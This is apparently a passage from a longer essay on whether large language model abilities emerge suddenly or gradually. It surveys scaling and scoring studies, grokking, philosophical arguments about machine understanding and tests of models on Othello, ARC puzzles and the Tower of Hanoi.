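When researchers score only whole answers, a model that gets 80 per cent of steps right appears to have almost no ability, while one that gets 99 per cent right appears to have an impressive new one. Counting wrong steps instead shows steady progress. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true, but it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

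Multiple-choice questions create jumps in another way. A model may gradually raise the probability it gives the right option from 20 to 30 per cent, but its mark changes only when that option becomes the most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score grows steadily with scale but the test result shows only whether that score has passed a fixed threshold.

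Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. Even when only fully correct answers counted, the small models scored above chance once given enough questions. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

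Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That share would mean less if most of the tests used those rules anyway. The experiments on image-processing networks are more persuasive. The researchers took networks whose errors fell smoothly as the networks grew, and made an "ability" appear suddenly by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only when the error was below a cut-off.

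This explains a good deal of the 2022 evidence, especially long arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed flat. But they had also argued that harsh scoring of final answers cannot explain why the quality of the individual steps rises above chance, or why jumps occur in tasks with no intermediate steps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the explanation fails for some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fall below the formula's cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump.

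Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the question as contested. Even under their explanation, the jumps matter to users, because a model's usefulness can change suddenly when the model itself has changed gradually. For example, a computer program with one wrong line may not run at all, so someone who needs working programs cares about the all-or-nothing score.

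### A threshold in loss

Model size is a crude measure of how much a model has learned, since a small model trained on plenty of text can outperform a larger one trained on little. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

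On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores rose gradually. This is a mild threshold, because ability begins to grow at a certain point instead of arriving all at once.

Du and colleagues checked whether scoring explained the flat stretch on the exams by looking at the probability the models gave to the right option. That probability also stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2. A second measure, the Brier score, was already improving before that point. To compute it for one question, take the difference between the probability the model gives each option and the true value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, then square these differences and add them up. Lower scores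 are better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the same measure to make jumps disappear in the LaMDA models.

But the Brier score can improve even when a model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100 per cent averages 1.5. Giving every option 25 per cent improves the average to 0.75, but only because the model is no longer overconfident. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that a model was learning the answers all along.

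The case for a threshold is stronger for the exams than for the word problems, because Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the word problems. The word problems take several steps and earn credit only for the right final answer, so the 30-step arithmetic may explain much of their flat stretch. One of the two word-problem sets is also a translation of the other, so their shared threshold is less surprising.

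### Grokking

The clearest example of a network changing how it solves a problem comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on part of a table of such calculations and tested them on the rest. The networks soon got the training examples right but failed the others, which suggests that they had memorised the answers. Long afterwards, with no new examples, they began to get the others right too. In one run, the network mastered the training examples within a thousand training steps but took close to a million to master the rest. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking.

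In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113 and then examined its parameters and internal calculations. The network represented each number as an angle and added numbers by combining rotations, using the identity

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

The same method works on a clock. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five o'clock is at 150. These add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. A network that adds angles this way can add pairs of numbers it has never seen, whereas one that stores a table of answers cannot.

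During grokking, the change inside the network was more gradual than the jump in test scores. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method grew while the network was still relying on its memorised answers. The scores rose sharply when the network dropped those answers, under a training rule that penalised large parameters. So the network did acquire a new method, but it began to do so before the scores jumped.

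It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large language models. A grokking network trains on the same few thousand examples repeatedly, while a language model usually trains on far more text than it can memorise. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model might nevertheless master one pattern in its data, such as addition, long before it learns the rest.

Some sudden changes do occur in language models. Michaud and colleagues cite research by Olsson and others on "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Induction heads form in a distinct transition during training and appear in models of many sizes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary, change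 abruptly at the same point in training. Because none of these measures grades the text as pass or fail, harsh scoring is an unlikely cause.

### Luck in training

Most graphs of ability against size show one model at each size, because training a large model is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters and the order of its training data.

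In one of their tasks, networks trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. They trained networks of each size with 200 random seeds. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The likelihood of success rose gradually with network size.

A gradual rise in the chance of success can look like a jump. If the chance is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent at four network sizes, a researcher who trains one network at each size may well see two failures followed by two successes. The ability would seem to appear at the third size, though nothing special happens there. Another researcher using different random seeds might see it appear at the second size or the fourth.

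Zhao and colleagues did find a real threshold, at a smaller size. Networks with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, but successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers. Most three-layer networks still failed, so a graph showing only one run at each size would have placed the threshold at too large a size.

The two groups were still visible when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of loss, so the scoring rule had not created them. In another experiment, the networks had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one that depends on the structure of the sentence and one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The second rule turns "The dog that can bark is sleeping" into "Can the dog that bark is sleeping?" Networks with three layers scored about 70 per cent on sentences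 that distinguish the rules. With six layers, each network applied one rule consistently, so most scored 100 per cent and some, which had learned the wrong rule, scored 0.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models 80 times, so they took a model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last layers with 80 different seeds and retrained each version on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some of the models scored almost zero and others 25 per cent or more. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so the main difference was that the second group had learned to give valid answers. A model three times as large learned to do this with every seed. This supports the idea that luck matters near a threshold, but the skill is modest, and nobody has run the experiment on models the size of GPT-6.

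### Many small skills under one curve

If abilities arrive in steps, the smoothness of the scaling law needs an explanation. Michaud and colleagues propose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has or lacks each one. Some skills, such as ending a sentence with a full stop, are useful all the time, while others, such as completing a line of a rarely quoted poem, hardly ever matter. In their account, models learn the most useful skills first.

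They assume that the skill ranked $k$ is needed with a probability proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, so that skills become rarer in a regular way down the list. A model that has learned the first $n$ still makes bad predictions whenever it needs one of the others. Adding up those cases gives

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

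which is a power law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times the parameters holds ten times as many skills, and the loss also follows a power law in the number of parameters. Each skill arrives suddenly, but its effect on the average is too small to see.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed that this can happen using a problem they invented. Given a string of bits, a network had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd or even. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three positions, and some versions appeared far more often than others. The networks learned each version abruptly, generally the common ones before the rare ones, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law.

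The pattern is less clear in real text. In the Pythia models, the loss on some individual tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell across several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the gradual improvement as many skills contributing to each prediction. The same smooth curves would appear if there were no separate skills, so the data are consistent with the theory but don't give it much support.

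The theory also usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time, though it predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). That paper offers a "domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the learning of the next. This model fits published scaling laws somewhat better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on the idea of discrete skills to explain why a larger model helps less when developers run short of new text. Its explanation is that repeated passes over the same text do not supply examples of new rare skills.

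*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who grouped the examples in a language model's data and found breakthroughs on some groups that the overall loss had concealed. It also cites work by Liu and colleagues, in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The ability to do a task that needs five skills can therefore appear suddenly when the model learns the fifth, even if it learned the first four over a long period.

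### A stricter meaning of emergence

Wei and colleagues defined emergence by what a model can do at different sizes. Physicists often use the word more strictly, for cases when a simple description of the whole can replace a complicated description of the parts. For example, an engineer can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature, pressure and volume without tracking its molecules. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) apply this stricter sense to language models in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They argue that researchers have to show both that a system has a new ability and that it has acquired an internal organisation that can be described with fewer variables than its individual parts.

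A model's curve of test scores, whether steep or smooth, does not show whether the model meets this standard, because it describes only the model's output. Nanda's network seems to meet it fairly well, since a handful of rotations can describe how it adds, in place of thousands of separate parameters. Researchers have identified components such as induction heads in large language models, but they have no comparably short description of how such a model writes an essay or proves a theorem. Whether this kind of organisation would amount to understanding is a separate question.

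Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which they associate with solving problems faster and with fewer resources. A model that grew a thousand times larger and could do a thousand more things would have gained capabilities, but they would consider it more intelligent only if it could do more with fewer resources. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning.

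### OpenAI's record of its own models

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's models had predicted text since GPT-3.5. His post, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, uses log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the test material came from OpenAI's internal code. The middle column below converts each figure to the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

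| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further new abilities, not yet known |

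These small differences compound across tokens. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about 3.3 million times as probable ($e^{0.15 \times 100}$).

Pachocki describes these abilities as emerging from progress on a single number. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and he says that groundbreaking results began once it moved to a model at about 0.76. He adds that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. This account does not establish a change in kind. An open problem is either solved or not, and one bad step can make a proof fail, so steady improvement could produce the same burst of success. Partial marks for the earlier models' attempts would help to distinguish steady improvement from a sudden change, but OpenAI has not published any.

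The newsletter writer thezvi raises another doubt in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The link between lower perplexity and better mathematics may be partly a coincidence of timing, because almost everything about the models was improving over the same period. The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about AI progress, is concerned that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A change like that could hide real progress, because longer tokens divide the same total loss among fewer tokens and so raise the average. For example, a file with a total loss of 91 has an average loss of 0.91 if it is divided into 100 tokens, but about 0.96 if it is divided into 95.

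Comparing models from different companies requires the same tokens and the same test material. Microsoft had access to both and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, which it described as close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, so we can't tell what share of the avoidable loss an improvement removes. A drop from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable loss if the lowest achievable loss is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3.

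### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from training after the first stage (pre-training) and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model problems, check its answers and strengthen the patterns of reasoning that led to correct ones. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. GPT-5 used less computing in pre-training than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, partly because companies were short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve performance.

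OpenAI's breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 with o3 came during this flat stretch, and scaling laws for pre-training could not have predicted it.

The 30-step arithmetic suggests how longer reasoning could have such a large effect. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time solves 4 per cent of problems. If it learns to check its work and catches nine in ten of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 99 per cent and it solves 74 per cent. This general habit of checking would greatly improve its results on every long problem, even if it had learned nothing new about the subject.

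Pre-training still seems to matter for whether this works. In the 2022 experiments, asking a model to reason step by step helped only if it had more than roughly 100 billion parameters. Pachocki likewise says that GPT-4's skill at such reasoning prompted OpenAI to develop it further. On this account, scale first made reasoning possible and later training made it reliable, so neither pre-training loss nor size alone would show when the ability became useful. Perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so the improvements of 2026 combine better prediction with better reasoning.

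### From one skill to general intelligence

A jump in one skill is usually weak evidence about general intelligence. If generality is the share of 100 tasks that a system can do, a system that suddenly masters one of them, such as three-digit addition, gains one percentage point. Generality would jump only if many abilities improved at the same time.

Scores on many tests could rise at once if the tests all depended on the same skill. Plausible candidates are checking one's work and learning from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from learning from examples in the prompt, combined with memory and knowledge of language. Their conclusion is evidence against dozens of separate leaps, but it is consistent with improvement in a single skill raising scores on many tests. A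 shared skill might explain the common threshold that Du and colleagues found on four tests, though nobody has identified one.

A definition of AGI, like a scoring rule, can make steady progress look sudden. Some definitions require a machine to pass in every domain, just as some scoring rules require every step of an answer to be right. Suppose a system's chance of passing in each of ten unrelated domains rises steadily from 80 to 98 per cent. Its chance of passing in all ten rises from 11 to 82 per cent. AGI would seem to arrive abruptly under that definition, but gradually if the definition averaged the domains instead.

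To show a real leap in general intelligence, researchers would need to find many unrelated abilities improving at about the same point, on tests that give partial credit and in more than one training run. They would also need to find a change inside the models that accounted for the improvement. No experiment has yet shown all of this for a large language model.

Gaining a single skill can still take a system across the threshold if that skill is the last one missing, as lasting memory is for the imaginary Ledger under Legg's definition. An engineer might add that memory in a day with a new design, without any scaling.

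## Arguments and experiments about understanding

Some philosophers argue that a machine could answer every question correctly and still understand nothing. They may mean that its grasp of a subject is shallow, so it will fail when the questions change. Or they may mean that its words have no meaning for it, or that it experiences nothing, however well it performs.

If Ledger, the imaginary system that does office work, has a shallow grasp of bookkeeping, its employer will eventually find mistakes. But the employer will never notice that Ledger's words mean nothing to it if its bookkeeping is faultless. Most definitions of AGI concern what a machine can do, so under them only a shallow grasp would count against Ledger's generality.

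### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a book of rules, in English, for handling Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the conversation. A computer running a program also just handles symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

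The best-known answer to Searle, the systems reply, is that the whole system might understand Chinese although the man does not. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules and his notes, much as a processor is only one part of a computer. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think this assumes what it sets out to prove. When the man says in English that he doesn't understand Chinese, he may be reporting on only one of two sets of processes in his head.

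The story also depends on an intuition about a man with a rule book, and that intuition is a poor guide to a process as large as a modern model. If a model needs a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word, a man doing one operation a second would take about 32,000 years to produce the same word.

If Searle's Chinese room argument is sound, a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. Scaling would not help, since a larger model only adds more rules. But the argument concerns meaning rather than generality, and it sets no limit on what programs can do, because it assumes that the room's answers are already perfect.

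### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. The machine finds a listed conversation that starts like the current one and types the next line. It would pass Turing's imitation game, yet Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster. If he is right, behaviour alone can never prove intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how a system produces its behaviour. A longer list would allow longer conversations without making the machine more intelligent.

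Nobody could build this machine, because the list would be too long. If the other person makes 50 remarks in the hour and has ten sensible choices each time, the list needs $10^{50}$ conversations, which is roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A real machine that talks sensibly for an hour has to use something far more compact than a list, such as regularities in language or in the world.

Block's argument bears indirectly on generality. His machine converses perfectly for an hour and is useless after that, which someone could predict from knowing how it works but not from reading a transcript of the first hour.

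### The octopus and the structure of text

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict how one of them will reply to the other. It has never seen the islands or anything on them. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. It manages small talk well enough, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

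Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually involves something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text has no access to that relation. If they are right, scaling a text-only model can't give it meaning.

The story also includes a prediction about performance, which is relevant to generality, and the prediction has turned out to be a poor one. Bender and Koller gave a similar request for help to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got nothing useful, but current models give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a model's training text includes the writing of many people who know about bears.

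One reply to Bender and Koller is that text carries much of the structure of the world. Suppose a collection of letters mentions the distances between many pairs of towns. A reader who has never visited any of them could work out a map and use it to plan a route between two towns that no letter mentions together. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further and suggests language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In humans, language and reasoning are separate enough that people who lose their speech to brain damage can still play chess and do mathematics, but Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no such clean separation.

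A reader still can't tell from the map which places on Earth the names refer to, so the reply doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, at least for models trained only on text. Many current models also learn from images, so the octopus is not a close comparison for them.

### A board inside a network

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of structure in a network they had trained on the board game Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. In Othello, a new disc turns over any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour, so a move can change squares other than the one listed. Even so, almost every move the trained network predicted was legal.

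The researchers then trained a probe, a second, smaller network, to predict from the first network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Its predictions were mostly right, so the activity contained information about the board. To test whether the first network used that information, they altered the activity so that the probe would predict a different disc on one square. The first network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced it. This is good evidence that the network had built a model of the board and used it to choose moves.

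In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether Othello networks would also use the board in new tasks. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained a network briefly on a small sample of labelled games, and examined its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relied on the board would give those sequences the same label.

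On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 after training on 20 million games. A transformer without that training scored 0.71, so the training had not helped. Training helped four other types of network, but none scored above 0.68. The networks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the whole board, the board it produced often had some discs wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves.

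These results are compatible with Li's, because a network can keep track of enough of the board to find a legal move, which is all its training rewarded, without being able to use that knowledge for much else. This limitation matters for generality because networks that scored better on the test also did better at new tasks, such as judging which colour had more discs.

### Orbits without gravity

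In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets accurately, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that also applies beyond orbits. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits accurately would also learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated positions of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

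They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. After seeing 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the others poorly. The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. Three of them did not include distance at all. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law.

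That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's orbit barely depends on its mass when the sun is far heavier. The orbit model therefore had little chance of learning the masses, while the other model received them. But this does not explain why distance was missing, since the model could compute it from the positions.

The model was also tiny by current standards and was trained only on orbits. Newton's law appears many times in a large language model's training data, so the model doesn't need to discover it. The experiment is more useful as a warning about the reply to the octopus argument. The data may contain the structure of the world, and a network may predict the data very well without learning that structure in a form it can use elsewhere.

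### Defining a concept and using it

When a pupil correctly explains what a haiku is, a teacher usually assumes that the pupil could also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time, so a few questions are enough to reveal it.

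Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, and let $f^*$ be the correct one. A small set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if only people with the correct interpretation get all of them right:

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

If a model misunderstands a concept in ways that no person does, it can answer the keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

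"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even for concepts they had defined correctly, they misjudged whether an example fit the concept about 27 per cent of the time and failed 40 per cent of the tasks that required them to write or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

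These failures matter for generality because a user who relied on the model's definition would run into them. But the pattern may not be unique to models. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, and many students can recite the definition of an equilibrium in game theory without being able to find one. The researchers partly answer this objection by counting only concepts for which a model had also classified several examples correctly, but this improved the models' results on further examples only modestly.

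In a separate test, each model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether its own example was valid. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than guessing. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04, so this kind of self-contradiction is not inherent to language models.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the idea to newer models and to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They tested Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 400 public puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to do five other things with its rule:

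- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The three best models solved 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual way. Each of the five models passed all five additional tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. On one puzzle that it solved, GPT-5.4 failed every additional test.

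A large drop is partly due to requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time if its failures were unrelated. Chance also affects which puzzles a model passes. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. Nobody gave people the full set of tests, and most people couldn't write the program.

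Models did much worse on 50 new puzzles, passing all five tests on only 1 to 8 per cent of them. The researchers think these puzzles are somewhat harder than ARC-AGI-1, so the drop may be partly due to difficulty, and partly to the models' familiarity with the public puzzles. But the models also frequently contradicted rules they had written down correctly, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

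### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also give the right answer for a reason that would fail on other problems. ConceptARC is a set of 480 fairly easy grid puzzles about 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for each puzzle's finished grid and the rule behind it, then judged whether the rule used the intended concept.

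In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule happened to fit the examples but produced the wrong answer on the test grid. In other cases, a rule of this kind gave the right answer.

With the grids written as numbers, o3 solved about 76 per cent of the puzzles, while people who saw pictures solved 73 per cent. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27 per cent of its correct answers, compared with about 7 per cent for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules for another 19 per cent of people's correct answers. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26 per cent, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap is probably smaller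 than the reported gap of about 20 percentage points.

The scores could also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures and could run Python programs, it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of them but produced a correct grid for only 29 per cent.

In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues repeated this kind of test in *ConceptARC at Scale*, with 1,600 new puzzles and eight freely downloadable models. Each puzzle had ten test grids instead of the usual few, so a lucky shortcut was less likely to work on all of them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1 per cent, so it apparently found a reliable rule for some puzzles. It did best on puzzles about finding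 the centre and worst on those about counting.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that, in Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar internal activity even when they looked different. The activity for a puzzle was closer to that for another with the same operation than to that for one with a different operation 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Sharing a concept had a weaker effect, at 65 per cent. This suggests that the model has some abstract representation of each operation. However, the researchers have not altered the activity to see whether the answers change, as Li and colleagues did with Othello, so nobody knows whether the model uses this representation.

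### Long puzzles and the limits of the test

The most widely publicised of these experiments came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles that can be made steadily longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving a stack of $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

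The researchers tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with versions that answered without long reasoning. Those versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method in advance made no meaningful difference.

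*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, argued that the test caused the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 13 discs would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens. Some answers broke off with a remark that the pattern continued. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three. The versions with six or more pairs have no solution, but the models still received zero for not solving them. In a small preliminary test, Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and most of the programs were right.

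Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper, leaving out the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 discs. They pointed out that the models made their first mistakes long before reaching any output limit, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and within the first 100 or so moves with ten. This answers the point about output limits well, but occasional errors could still produce the collapse. The table shows what would happen to a model that made each move correctly 99 per cent of the time.

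| Discs | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

Such a model would make its first mistake around move 100 on average. Occasional slips would also explain why providing the method didn't help, since a model that already knew the method could still slip when carrying it out.

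The river puzzle with three pairs of people is stronger evidence for Apple's conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, but in the river puzzle, which takes only 11 crossings, it typically broke a rule after about four. Neither output limits nor rare slips can explain this. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. If so, their skill depended on familiarity, which would be a real limit on generality.

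Apple's researchers did not let the models write programs, because they wanted to test reasoning rather than tool use. They cite Searle's Chinese room to show that someone can use a tool without understanding the problem. But under Searle's argument, a model that did every step itself would lack understanding too, so the argument does not support the distinction between reasoning and tool use.

The models Apple tested were also far behind the best models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show that it could plan in unfamiliar settings. But Astra saw the result of each move, whereas the models Apple tested had to write out the whole solution without feedback.

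### A workspace for thoughts that can become words

Many theories of the human mind distinguish processing that people are unaware of, such as keeping their balance, from thoughts they can report and reason with. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported something similar in Anthropic's Claude.

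The researchers used a method called the Jacobian lens to find patterns inside Claude that correspond to things it could say. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.) They call the set of these patterns the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary, when the pattern for "France" is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

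These findings bear on generality because the Othello and orbit networks seemed to learn information in a form suited to one task, whereas Claude apparently keeps some information in a form that many tasks can use. The researchers intervened in the model, so their evidence is stronger than a correlation. They work for the company that makes Claude, but *J-Space*, an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

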